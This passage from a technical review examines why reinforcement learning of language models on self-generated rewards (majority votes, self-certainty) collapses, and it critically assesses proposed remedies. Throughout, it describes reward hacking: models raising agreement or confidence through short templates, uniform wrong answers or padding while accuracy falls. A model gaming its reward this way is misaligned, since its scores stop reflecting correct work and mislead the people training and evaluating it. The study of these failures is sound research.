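A confidence reward is useful only if correct responses tend to score higher than incorrect ones. Jin's team tested this at step 105 by generating eight programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench v5 and comparing the confidence scores of those that passed the tests with the scores of those that failed. They used the *rank-biserial correlation*, which they computed from the Mann–Whitney $U$ test. With $n_1$ correct and $n_2$ incorrect programs, there are $n_1n_2$ ways to pair one of each, and $U$ is the number of pairs in which the correct program has the higher score, with ties counting as half. The correlation is

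$$r=\frac{2U}{n_1n_2}-1$$

It is 1 if every correct program scores above every incorrect one, 0 if neither kind tends to score higher, and −1 if the order is reversed.

Suppose two correct programs have self-certainty scores of 24 and 27, and three incorrect ones have 22, 25 and 26. The correct program scores higher in four of the six pairs of one correct and one incorrect program, so $r$ is 0.33. After more training, the correct programs score 34 and 36 and the incorrect ones 33, 35 and 37. All five scores have risen by 9 to 11, but the correct program now scores higher in only three pairs, so $r$ is 0.

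Jin and colleagues found this kind of change with all four confidence rewards. Correct and incorrect programs both scored higher, the two groups overlapped more, and $r$ was lower than in the model trained on verified rewards. They attribute the weaker separation to confidence rising equally for both groups. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding the same amount to every score changes neither $r$ nor GRPO's advantages. For $r$ to fall, some incorrect programs must have moved above correct ones in the ranking.

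The compared models started from the same weights and trained on the same problems, so the difference in $r$ appears to be an effect of the reward, though there was only one run of each. It is unclear whether the weaker separation caused the loss of accuracy, because the team measured the separation at step 105, after accuracy had peaked. Seeing which came first would require a measurement from the first 50 steps. Jin, Gao and colleagues found in a separate study that training on verified rewards can also narrow the gap in confidence, so verified rewards aren't a neutral baseline.

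The correlation also appears to pool programs from all the problems, whereas GRPO compares only samples for the same problem. If a model is confident and right on every easy problem, and unconfident and wrong on every hard one, $r$ is 1, but the reward can't teach the model anything about correctness because no problem has both a right and a wrong sample.

A response's average self-certainty can rise even when only some of its tokens become more certain. For example, if half the tokens score 22 and half score 26, the average is 24. If the second half rises to 46, the average reaches 34, although the first half hasn't changed. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* measures self-certainty token by token and finds that its variance within a response rises above its initial level in all three models studied. In two of the paper's runs, on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct,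 self-certainty rose while accuracy on MATH fell to zero. Variance rose as accuracy fell, but these measurements don't show that the higher variance caused the decline.

### Does entropy decide the outcome?

Zhang and colleagues attribute both the gain and the loss to falling entropy. They also argue that a model that starts with high entropy has more to gain, and they support this by mixing the weights of a base model and an instruction-tuned one.

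He et al. object that entropy is a consequence of sharpening and doesn't determine whether sharpening helps. In two model families, they compared a base model with a version that had already had supervised training, training both with majority votes as the reward. Both base models started with higher entropy, yet they had lower reward accuracy and collapsed sooner. If high entropy improved reasoning, the base models should have done better.

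The objection is a good reason not to use entropy as a forecast, but it doesn't fully address the original claim. A base model may have the most to gain from learning the format and also be the first to collapse, so both teams could be right about the stage they studied. The comparison is also a correlation across four models, and supervised training changes much more than entropy. It doesn't show whether the fall in entropy during a run does damage.

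### Can verified rewards repair a collapsed model?

Jin and colleagues took checkpoints from their confidence runs and trained them for 40 more steps with GRPO on real test cases. They had hoped that confidence rewards might serve as a first stage that used few resources. The table gives each run's best reported accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5 after the switch, along with trajectory entropy at the step-105 checkpoint. GRPO from scratch reached 15.4% accuracy.

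| Reward before the switch | Entropy at step 105 | Switched at step 50 | Switched at step 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 0.14 | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Top-two gap | about 0.13 | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Token-level entropy | about 0.13 | 15.1% | 14.8% |
| Average log-probability | about 0.08 | 14.3% | 13.9% |

The step-50 results are not really recoveries. The self-certainty run was at its peak of 15.2% around step 50, so 40 steps on verified rewards left it where it was. The model trained on the top-two gap had not yet collapsed at that point, since its entropy was still about 0.8.

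With self-certainty, a later switch did lasting harm. Accuracy after the extra training was 12.5% from the step-80 checkpoint and 12.0% from step 105. The paper's main text reports the same pattern for all four rewards and says that GRPO could not recover the later checkpoints. Its appendix doesn't support this for the other three, where the two checkpoints differ by 0.3 or 0.4 points. The test has 279 problems with four attempts each, so that difference is three to five programs out of 1,116, compared with about 35 for self-certainty.

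Jin's team blame the failure to recover on lost entropy, which removes the variation between samples that GRPO needs. The table supports this only in part. The model with the lowest entropy was the only one to lose accuracy during the extra training, falling from 13.9% to 12.9%. However, the self-certainty model had slightly more entropy than the other three but recovered the least, so entropy at the switch does not predict how much accuracy a model will regain.

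This experiment supports a causal claim better than most of the measurements above, because the team chose when to switch and gave each checkpoint the same further training. More self-certainty training before the switch lowered accuracy after 40 verified steps. The experiment doesn't show that the loss is permanent. The model first trained on token-level entropy was still improving when its run ended, and the one first trained on the top-two gap was slowly writing longer responses again.

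## How the model, the data and the settings change when collapse comes

Collapse comes sooner when a model trains on more than a few hundred problems, draws more samples for each, or makes more updates from the same samples. The starting model matters at least as much. With the same reward and training problems, one model's reward accuracy fell to almost nothing within 40 steps, while another's stayed above 0.8 for the whole run. Changing the settings mostly delayed collapse and rarely prevented it.

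### How many problems the model trains on

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes on random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 DAPO problems. Every run made 600 updates on 32 problems each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the agreement reward kept rising while the true reward fell. When they repeated the runs on the three smallest subsets with three random seeds, the 32-problem run never collapsed and the 512-problem run always did, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

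Since the number of updates was fixed, the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest subset but only about 1.2 times in the largest. One or two votes per problem are too few for the model to sharpen towards a wrong answer on each problem separately, in the way the sharpening theorem describes. In the largest subsets, the damage must have spread between problems through the model's shared parameters.

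He's team suggest that a model trained on few problems overfits to them without changing its general behaviour, while a large set forces a broad shift in behaviour. As evidence, they report that after 600 steps the KL divergence from the reference model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

The printed formula is for the divergence over a whole response, but 0.057 must be a different quantity, probably an average per token. The 32-problem model ended up giving the same answer in nearly all its samples. If that answer had a probability of 0.4 at the start, this change alone requires a divergence of at least 0.92 nats over the whole response.

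A more serious limitation is that they measured drift on each model's own training problems. Overfitting should produce a large drift on those problems and a small one elsewhere, so the test needs unseen problems. The drift could also just as easily be a result of collapse as its cause.

The way GRPO works suggests another explanation, which nobody has tested. With a set of 32 problems and 32 problems per step, the model trains on the whole set at every step. Once nearly every group is unanimous, those groups produce no update and training almost stops. A larger set keeps supplying problems on which the samples still disagree, so the shared parameters keep changing.

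The run on 32 problems whose votes were nearly all wrong also did not collapse, and either explanation could account for this. That run used the same settings as the ordinary 32-problem run, so the stability of small sets does not depend on the votes being right.

In a separate comparison, the team trained for one pass through each of four mathematics datasets. The runs on the two largest, with about 40,000 and 56,000 problems, showed clear reward hacking, while those on 8,000 and 17,000 problems were still steady or improving. But at 64 problems per update, one pass takes about 125 updates on the smallest dataset and 875 on the largest, so this comparison, unlike the 600-step experiment, can't separate the effect of dataset size from that of training length.

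### Test-time training on 40 and 279 problems

Test-time training should be safe if small training sets are, because a benchmark has few questions. He et al. trained the same model with vote-based rewards in separate runs on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and on the full DAPO set, using 40 problems per update in both. On the 40 problems, the agreement reward and the true reward both rose and then levelled off. Accuracy improved on AMC 2023 and on AIME 2024, which was not in the training data. On the full DAPO set, accuracy rose and then fell.

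Test-time training on programming problems did not go as well. Jin and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter code model on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench v5 with each of their four confidence rewards. Responses became much shorter at around step 70. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy on those problems fell from 16% to 10%, and with token-level entropy it stayed at about 14%. With the top-two gap, the share of repeated text reached 0.18, compared with less than 0.05 for the other rewards. With the average log-probability, the model solved about 80% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in 32 attempts at step 50, but that share then declined.

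Jin's team conclude that test-time training slows the decline without stopping it. There is good evidence that the decline continues but less evidence that it slows, because self-certainty lost about six points both here and in the longer main run. The amount of training is also unclear. The paper describes three passes over the 279 problems, which would take about 13 updates at the default of 64 problems per update, yet the results run to step 136. Either the model saw each problem about 31 times or the batches were much smaller than the default.

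The two test-time results don't contradict each other, because a set of 279 problems falls between the largest size that stayed stable in He's experiments and the smallest that collapsed. The difference in rewards could also matter, because updates stop once votes are unanimous but continue with confidence scores. A small dataset may therefore protect a model that trains on votes but not one that trains on confidence. Training the same model on the same 32 problems, once with each reward, could test this.

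### Mixing a base model with an instruction-tuned one

Zhang and colleagues found that confidence rewards improved base models but did little for instruction-tuned ones, which have had further training to follow requests. To test their view that high starting entropy explains the difference, they averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned counterpart:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}}+(1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

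They then trained each model with self-certainty as the reward.

| Share of instruction-tuned weights, $r$ | Starting entropy (nats) | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.812 | significant |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | significant |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | significant |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | significant |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | little or none |
| 1 (instruction-tuned model) | 0.377 | little or none |

As the team predicted, the four models with the highest entropy improved and the other two did not. But the pattern is odd if entropy is the cause. Entropy fell by 0.22 nats between $r=0.10$ and $r=0.15$ and the model still improved, but the gain disappeared between $r=0.15$ and $r=0.20$, where entropy fell by only 0.05 nats.

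Mixing the weights changes more than entropy. Zhang's counts for Qwen2.5-3B showed that its early gain came from writing answers in the required format. A mixed model with enough instruction-tuned weights may already do this and so have nothing easy left to learn. Counting correctly formatted answers for each mixture before training would help separate the effect of formatting from that of entropy.

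### Which models last longest

He and colleagues asked how long a model can train on votes before it collapses. The comparison of base and further-trained models mentioned earlier, which used the full DAPO set, shows the timing. Reward accuracy for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to near zero by step 200, but it stayed above 0.8 throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a related model trained on long worked solutions. The base model Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a version with supervised fine-tuning improved at first and collapsed later.

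Zhang's team found that further-trained models gain little, and He's team found that they are more stable. Both can be true because the studies measured different things. A model that already follows the required format has little to gain in the first 20 updates, and its majority answers may be correct more often at the start, which would delay collapse.

The disagreement also shrinks when the models are compared more carefully. In an appendix, He's team report that the ordinary instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, behaved like the base model, with the agreement reward reaching 1.0 by step 180. Only the distilled Qwen model and one specialised in mathematics stayed stable, with agreement between 0.3 and 0.6. The instruction-tuned Llama model lasted longer than the other Llama models, but it also collapsed. Instruction tuning alone therefore doesn't reliably prevent collapse. Extensive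 training on mathematical reasoning seems to help more, at least in the Qwen family.

The distilled model is not always stable under self-generated rewards. Jin and colleagues used the same model for their main experiments on code, where its responses collapsed under all four confidence rewards. The task differed as well as the reward, so we can't say which was responsible. The model's high reward accuracy in He's runs may also be partly an artefact of the 7,168-token limit on responses. A response cut off before its answer would normally get no reward from either the vote or a check against the correct answer, which counts as a match.

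The difference between Qwen and Llama is large, but its cause is unknown. Llama-3.1-8B may be unstable to begin with, since Jin, Gao and colleagues saw it repeat itself endlessly even under verified rewards. He and colleagues also mention concerns that some models had already been trained on benchmark problems. If a model had been trained on the answers, its majority answers would be correct more often at the start, so it would look more stable.

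In He's comparisons, the smaller models stayed stable for longer. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter OctoThinker model, from the Llama family, lasted about 40 steps longer than the 8-billion version. He's team suggest that larger models fit noisy rewards faster, but they compared only two pairs of models. Jin's results do not show the same trend. Self-certainty worked best on their 4-billion-parameter model and failed on both the 1.5- and the 7-billion-parameter ones, though these three models came from different lines and so differed in more than size.

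### Collapse as a test of a model

He's team measured the timing of collapse with the *Model Collapse Step*, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% while a model trains on majority votes. They proposed it as an efficient way to choose which base model to train with verified rewards. They reasoned that a model whose preferences are often correct will collapse later and also learn more from true rewards.

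The measure was tested on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families by comparing each model's collapse step with its gain on AIME 2024 from one pass through the DAPO problems with verified rewards. Models that collapsed later gained more. The collapse step predicted the gain better than a common alternative, the difference between the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts and the share it solves in a single attempt.

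To save time, the team used settings that speed up collapse. The seven models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195, a total of 662 steps. With 32 problems per step, 8 samples per problem and 7,000 tokens per response, these runs used about 1.19 billion tokens. Verified training of all seven models would take 6.66 billion, or 5.6 times as many. With the team's default of 64 problems per step, the ratio would be 2.8.

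Seven models are a small sample, and they fall into two groups. Three collapse by step 22, and four survive past step 110. If the measure only separated the three weak models from the four strong ones, a random split would do as well once in 35 tries. The groups may also follow the model families, in which case the collapse step would be little help in choosing within a family. The gains come from a single test of 30 problems, and the team checked the measure only on the models they had used to develop it.

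The team also claim that the measure needs no known answers, but reward accuracy can't be computed without them. A version without them might use the point when agreement jumps to 1.0, but the team would have to show that this predicts gains equally well.

### Samples and updates

He and colleagues varied one setting at a time for five self-generated rewards on mathematics, and Jin and colleagues did the same for four confidence rewards on code.

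In He's runs on majority votes, the model collapsed sooner with more samples per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but with 8 or fewer it did not collapse at any point in the pass. This is surprising, because a vote among more samples is usually more accurate. The team thinks a larger group pushes the model more strongly towards the majority answer.

Unanimous groups may also play a part, because they produce no update. If the leading answer has a probability of 0.9, a group of eight samples is unanimous 43% of the time, but a group of 32 is unanimous only 3% of the time. Larger groups therefore keep producing updates on problems where the model already strongly favors one answer.

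Three of He's four confidence rewards also failed sooner with 16 or more samples, while self-certainty was unaffected. In Jin's runs, self-certainty was the only reward that clearly did better with fewer samples. Verified rewards gave 15.3% to 15.6% accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5 regardless of the number of samples. The table shows the final accuracy in per cent for Jin's confidence rewards. The default settings were 16 samples, a temperature of 1.0, no KL penalty and one pass over each batch of samples.

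| Setting changed | Self-certainty | Token-level entropy | Average log-probability | Top-two gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 9.3 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.3 |
| 12 samples | 14.2 | 12.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 8 samples | 14.6 | 13.1 | 14.1 | 13.4 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 | 13.4 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 12.1 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty of 0.005 | 13.0 | 12.7 | 14.2 | 14.1 |
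| Three passes over each batch | 9.2 | 8.3 | 13.2 | 14.2 |

Much of the five-point gap between 8 and 16 samples with self-certainty may be due to training length, because the default runs were among the longest.

The two teams agree more clearly on the number of updates per batch. By default, He's team made one update per step, using all 64 problems. When they split each batch into 64 parts and made an update from each, training on votes collapsed within 20 steps. They blame stale rewards, since by the later updates the model has changed from the one that wrote the samples.

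But 20 such steps contain up to 1,280 updates, and He's most stable settings collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps of about one update each. The two runs therefore lasted for about the same number of updates. The size of the parts hardly affected self-certainty, which was again the exception.

In Jin's runs with self-certainty as the reward, three passes over each batch lowered accuracy to 9.2% by step 103, a level the default run reached at step 200. Accuracy was lowest with token-level entropy as the reward, at 8.3%. With verified rewards, three passes and a looser clipping bound raised accuracy from 15.4% to 17.7%. Reusing samples speeds up learning of whatever is rewarded, so it helps when the reward is correct.

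### Temperature and the KL penalty

Sampling temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher temperature spreads probability more evenly. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1.0 have probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09 at a temperature of 0.6, and 0.76 and 0.24 at a temperature of 1.2.

In He's runs with votes as the reward, temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8 made the votes unreliable early in training. A temperature of 1.2 kept training stable for longer but lowered the best accuracy. It also delayed collapse when the reward was the raw probability or either of the two entropy-based rewards. When the reward was self-certainty, a temperature of 1.2 kept entropy high and accuracy low.

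Jin's team found the opposite on code. With all four rewards, the final score was lower at a temperature of 1.2 than at 0.8, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. They still recommend a high temperature, combined with stopping early. Their best checkpoints give this little support, because the score at 1.2 was higher than at 0.8 with two rewards, the same with one and lower with the other, and the differences were all less than a point.

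The paper's temperature runs support the earlier suggestion that responses shrink first and lengthen later. The paper reports that with token-level entropy, all three temperatures led to short responses. One of the three is the default setting, where the paper elsewhere says responses end at about 8,100 tokens. The two statements are consistent if the temperature comparison stops earlier.

Both teams found that a KL penalty of 0.005 helped only a little. In He's runs on votes, it delayed collapse by about 40 steps and made training noisier. With confidence rewards, it prevented collapse only for self-certainty, which was already the most stable. In Jin's runs, it slowed the rise in confidence on the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models but did little to improve final accuracy.

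Neither team tried a stronger penalty. By the earlier calculation, holding a majority answer near its starting probability would require a penalty about as strong as the reward, so a coefficient of 0.005 could be expected to delay sharpening at most. These sweeps don't show whether the model could still learn anything under a penalty strong enough to prevent collapse.

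## Trials of methods meant to prevent collapse

Tuning the usual settings mostly delays collapse, so researchers have also tried changing the update rule, the reward, or the source of the reward. Some of these changes kept a model accurate well after a run without them had failed, but no trial ran long enough to show that they prevent collapse permanently.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop when accuracy starts to fall, or to go back to an earlier checkpoint. In Bai's voting run with Qwen3-4B-Base, the best checkpoint scored more than 30 points higher on MATH500 than the last. Stopping after a fixed number of steps can't replace measuring accuracy, because the peak came after about 20 updates in several of Zhang's runs and after 400–600 steps in Shafayat's.

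Measuring accuracy requires only a small set of problems with known answers. With 300 labelled problems and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 2.6 points, which is small enough to detect a ten-point fall. Labelling 300 problems takes far less work than labelling the 7,500 in MATH, but in a field where nobody can supply reliable answers, even 300 may be impossible to get.

Entropy can be measured without labels and can give an early warning of collapse. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with self-certainty as the reward. Policy entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08 nats within 60 steps. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 72.9% at step 40, was still 64.8% at step 80, and had dropped to 22.4% by step 160. A stopping rule based on entropy could have ended this run close to its best point. But a threshold of 0.08 nats would also have stopped one of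 Jin, Gao and colleagues' successful GRPO runs on known answers, in which entropy ended far below that level.

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* tested several such thresholds as filters during training on self-certainty. The team left out responses whose self-certainty, variance or entropy passed a set value, or that were too short. Final accuracy was 62.7% without a filter. The filters on self-certainty, variance and length raised it to 64.3–65.6%, and the entropy filter lowered it to 61.4%. The test left out single responses rather than stopping the run, so it doesn't rule out thresholds as alarms. However, the team chose the thresholds by checking where accuracy began to fall in a preliminary run, which requires labels.

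Response length is an ambiguous sign of collapse because it can change in either direction. Responses shrank early in Jin's code runs but grew as the model collapsed in Joarder's run on votes alone. An alarm based on length would have to react to any abrupt change. Shafayat's team saw reward and KL divergence jump when the collapse happened, which is too late to stop training at the peak but early enough to return to a saved checkpoint, if one knows how far back to go.

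Another check that takes little compute would be to measure the share of problems that receive the same winning answer. On ordinary mathematics problems this share should be small, and it would approach 100% in a model that answers 1 to everything. The check would miss a model that settles on a different wrong answer for each problem. Calibrating any of these alarms would require past runs with known accuracy and a count of how often the alarm came before accuracy peaked, after it peaked, or not at all.

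### Changing the update

Bai's team, whose failed voting runs are described above, proposed M-GRPO as the remedy. It steadies the training target with a second copy of the model whose parameters slowly follow those of the trained model, and it drops samples with unusually low entropy. The slow copy smooths out sudden errors but still follows steady drift after a delay. If each update gives 99% of the weight to the copy's old parameters, the delay is about 100 updates. Bai's team also found that drawing more samples per problem delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

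Selective internal feedback (SIF) still rewards self-certainty but compares samples differently. It sorts the tokens of each response by self-certainty and averages the scores in ten windows of 100 tokens, spaced from the most certain tokens to the least. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows, so a response can no longer win by being extremely certain about only half of its tokens. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the other eligible samples for the same problem, and 0 otherwise. The update excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens, which are ineligible, and groups in which every reward is the same.

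SIF's length rule stops training if a model shrinks its responses to 100 tokens, as Joarder's did under self-certainty, because no responses are left to train on. The rule does not protect against padding. The reward also does not depend on correctness, so a wrong response still wins if it is more certain in every window.

The SIF team trained three models on MATH for 115 steps and tested them on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SIF averaged 39.19%, which is 4.71 points more than Intuitor, which rewards average self-certainty. The comparison favours Intuitor because it uses Intuitor's best checkpoint but SIF's last one. In the same comparison, SIF led by 1.26 points on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 1.83 points on Qwen3-1.7B.

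SIF's largest gain, on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, is the least relevant to collapse because that was the one model that kept improving under self-certainty in Zhang's runs. The result on Qwen3-1.7B is better evidence. Intuitor's accuracy on the MATH validation problems fell from 73.4% at step 30 to zero at step 80, while SIF stayed accurate to the end. But the paper's figures for Intuitor late in training range from 0% to 62.7% in different experiments, so it is uncertain how much SIF helped.

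Two controls suggest that the comparison across windows matters. When the team gave a reward of 1 to the two samples with the highest average self-certainty, accuracy peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%. When it randomly discarded 40% of the responses, accuracy ended at 15.1%. Neither turning certainty into a binary reward nor training on fewer samples was enough to prevent collapse.

### Combining votes with certainty

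Joarder's team started from the observation that votes and self-certainty fail in opposite ways. Rewarded with votes alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 71.8% on GSM8K at step 120 to zero at step 140, and its responses became longer and less predictable. Rewarded with self-certainty alone, it ended up writing templates of about 100 tokens with almost no entropy. Rambling text lowers certainty, and a confident template earns little from the votes if the answers differ, so rewarding both should make each failure less likely.

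In their method, the first reward is the share of readable answers that agree with the sample's own, plus a small bonus for the right format. The second is self-certainty. The team normalise each reward within the group before averaging the two, because self-certainty has much larger values than a vote share between 0 and 1. When they added the raw rewards before normalising, peak accuracy on GSM8K was 69.4% instead of 73.0%.

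With the combination, a model can still score highly on both rewards by writing the same short, confident text and the same answer for every problem. The trained model did roughly this. Its accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 65% and 73% through step 200, then fell to 56.6% at step 240 and 1.1% at step 260, with short, template-like responses.

The team therefore added a restraint called *KL-Cov*, which builds on the covariance lemma. For each token in a batch, it multiplies two quantities: how far the token's log-probability is above the batch average, and how far its advantage is above average. The 2% of tokens with the largest products should contribute most to the fall in entropy. For these tokens, KL-Cov removes GRPO's clipping and subtracts a penalty of

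$$\beta_{\text{cov}}\left|\log\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)\right|$$

with $\beta_{\text{cov}}=0.05$ by default. With this addition, accuracy on GSM8K was still 64.9% at step 340.

The penalty is probably not what stabilises the run. The team tried coefficients of 0.0005, 0.05 and 0.1, and all three runs stayed stable through step 280. For a token with an advantage of 1, the reward pushes the log-probability with a strength of about 1, while a penalty with a coefficient of 0.0005 pushes back with a strength of 0.0005, which should make almost no difference. Removing the clipping may have mattered more, or the one run without KL-Cov may have been unlucky. A run that removes the clipping for the same tokens without adding a penalty would help settle this.

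With self-certainty as the reward, KL-Cov alone raised accuracy on GSM8K at step 160 from 22.4% to 46.2%, but accuracy still fell below 1% after step 200.

### Rewarding small gradients

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, proposed a reward named VIGOR. For each response, they compute how strongly the model's parameters would have to change to make that response more likely, and they prefer responses that call for a small change. If $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token and $T$ the number of tokens, the score is

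$$S=-\sqrt{T}\;\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\ell\rVert_2$$

They rank the samples for each problem by this score and spread the rewards evenly from −1 to 1.

Rewarding small gradients is close to rewarding confidence. For one token, the gradient of the negative log-probability with respect to the logits is $p-e$, where $p$ is the vector of probabilities and $e$ has a 1 for the token drawn and 0 elsewhere. With two possible tokens, the length of this gradient is $\sqrt2\,(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the drawn token. The length is 0.28 when $p_y$ is 0.8 and 0.014 when it is 0.99. The parameter gradients are computed from the same vector, so they usually shrink too. A model that is certain of every token it writes therefore comes close to the maximum reward.

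The factor $\sqrt T$ corrects for response length. Gradients from different tokens partly cancel, so their average gets smaller in longer responses. Wen's team measured a norm of about 180 for responses of 250 tokens and 90 for responses of 1,000. Multiplying by $\sqrt T$ brings both to about 2,850. Without the correction, the 3-billion-parameter model lengthened its responses and scored 0.08% on GSM8K.

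The correction works for ordinary text but not fully for padding. If $G$ is the sum of the token gradients over $T$ tokens, the score is $-\lVert G\rVert/\sqrt T$. Text that the model can predict almost perfectly adds almost nothing to $G$, so doubling the length with such text improves the score by 29%. The trial capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which limits how much a model can gain from padding. VIGOR's responses were shorter than Intuitor's but about as repetitive, and both were more repetitive than those of a model trained on known answers.

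After training on MATH, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 69.8% on three mathematics benchmarks with VIGOR, 66.5% with Intuitor and 67.1% with known answers. The SIF team later trained three other models with VIGOR. Two of them scored lower than with Intuitor, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 24.7% before training to 21.6%.

VIGOR's ranking also quickly became much less informative. At step 10, samples ranked first were correct 70.5% of the time and those ranked last 52.7%. At step 20, the figures were 72.3% and 63.4%, so the gap had halved. Wen's team expect this as a model approaches convergence, but it also means the model can learn less from the reward.

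### Letting several models vote

RLCCF, a 2025 method, combines the votes of several models that train together. This can correct an error that only one of them makes. Suppose one model gives the wrong answer with probability 0.40 and the right one with probability 0.35, while another gives the wrong answer with probability 0.15 and the right one with probability 0.45. Averaged over both, the right answer leads by 0.40 to 0.275. The benefit should shrink as training goes on, because training on a shared vote pushes all the models toward the same answers. If the models start with the same mistake, the shared vote reinforces it.

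### Checking answers outside the model

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the vote only to propose an answer. A separate system translates the problem and the proposed answer into a formal statement and searches for a proof, which the proof checker Lean verifies. If the proof succeeds, samples with that answer receive a reward of 1 and the others 0. The method needs only one proof check per problem.

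If the system finds no proof, the answer may be wrong, or the translation or the search may have failed. For these cases, the team designed a fallback reward that compares the minority answers with one another. In the earlier example, five samples answer 12, two answer 7 and one answers 5, and 7 is correct. If the system can't prove 12, the fallback gives GRPO advantages of about −0.03 to each 12, +1.20 to each 7 and −2.27 to the 5.

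The correct answer is reinforced here only because it was the most common one after the majority answer. The majority answer's advantage is almost zero at the team's setting, although they describe the fallback as penalising it. The fallback is therefore a second vote that excludes the first winner, and the reward for these groups is still self-generated. If 12 had been right but hard to prove, the fallback would have reinforced a wrong answer.

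Proof checking can also approve wrong answers, because a proof can be valid even if the problem was translated into the wrong statement. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers the system approved were correct, and it approved 88.0% of the correct ones. For a language model used as a judge, the figures were 75.9% and 96.1%. Translation mistakes may well recur each time the same problem comes up, which would make them predictable enough for training to exploit.

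Chen and colleagues trained three models on MATH and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks.

| Model | Votes alone | Votes with proof and majority fallback | JURY-RL | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 28.3 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 30.6 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 34.2 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL roughly matched training on known answers. But the scores in the second and third columns differ by up to 7.3 points, even though both methods give the same reward by the paper's own formula. If the majority answer earns 1 whether or not the proof succeeds, the proof changes nothing and the method is plain voting. Chen's team attribute the gap to the harm done by rewarding an unproved majority. Unless the two implementations differ in some other way, the gap shows how much scores can vary between two runs of the same method. JURY-RL's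 lead over plain voting is smaller, at most 2.8 points.

Another way to bring in outside information is to label a few examples. In *Less Data Approximates More*, Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on cybersecurity and finance questions, using self-certainty as the reward along with a small set of verified worked solutions. For a question with a verified solution, the update combines the reward with a term that makes that solution more likely. The weight on this term depends on how much each reasoning step raised the model's probability for its own final answer, with more weight when the steps raised that probability only a little.

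The measure used to compute the weight ignores falls in probability, so a response in which the probability rises and falls can score higher than one in which it rises steadily. Ma's team limit this problem by treating only low values of the measure as informative and letting the weight level off at high values.

Starting from Qwen2.5-3B and using partial labels, the method averaged 54.1% across three cybersecurity benchmarks and one general benchmark, compared with 49.4% for self-certainty alone and 49.2% for GRPO. With full labels, GRPO scored slightly higher, at 57.0% to 56.7%. These results suggest that a few verified solutions help, but they compare only finished models, so they don't show how long the verified solutions prevent collapse during training.

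### Which runs outlasted the baseline?

A trial can be evidence that a method prevents collapse only if the treated run continues after the untreated run has failed. The table applies this test to the four trials that trained on MATH. A single accuracy figure means the paper reports one score instead of separate scores for the best and last checkpoints, and a dash means the main text gives no figure.

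| Method | Model | Steps | MATH500, best → last (%) | Entropy and length reported? | Ran past the baseline's collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and certainty (Joarder and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 340 | 53.6 → 2.4 | both | yes, then collapsed at step 240 |
| The same with KL-Cov | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 340 | 55.0 → 50.6 | both | yes, by 180 steps |
| The same with KL-Cov | Qwen2.5-3B | 340 | 64.0 → 62.2 | – | yes, by 60 steps |
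| The same with KL-Cov | Qwen2.5-7B | 240 | 75.2 → 73.4 | – | yes, by 140 steps |
| The same with KL-Cov | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 200 | 66.0 → 63.2 | – | no, the baseline only declined |
| SIF | Qwen3-1.7B | 115 | 79.3 → 78.9 | entropy | yes, by 35 steps |
| SIF | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 115 | 46.7 → 45.0 | – | yes, by about 75 steps |
| SIF | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 115 | 73.0 → 73.3 | – | no collapse reported |
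| VIGOR (Wen and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 198 | 76.2 | length | no, the baseline only declined |
| JURY-RL (Chen and colleagues) | three models | – | 49 to 76 | – | yes for confidence rewards, no for votes |

The baseline is self-certainty alone, except in the last row. For Joarder's runs on the two smaller Qwen2.5 models, collapse means that the score fell below half its peak.

Joarder's method has the strongest record. It outlasted the baseline on three models, and on the largest it ended within a point of a run trained on known answers. On the smallest model, however, its GSM8K score fell from 73.0% to 64.9%, while the run on known answers lost less than two points. The decline might have levelled off, or it might have been the start of a later collapse. The SIF paper cites Joarder's work under a title that describes the method as "collapse-free". The current title uses "collapse-resistant",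 which fits the evidence better. Joarder's team acknowledge that they ran each experiment only once.

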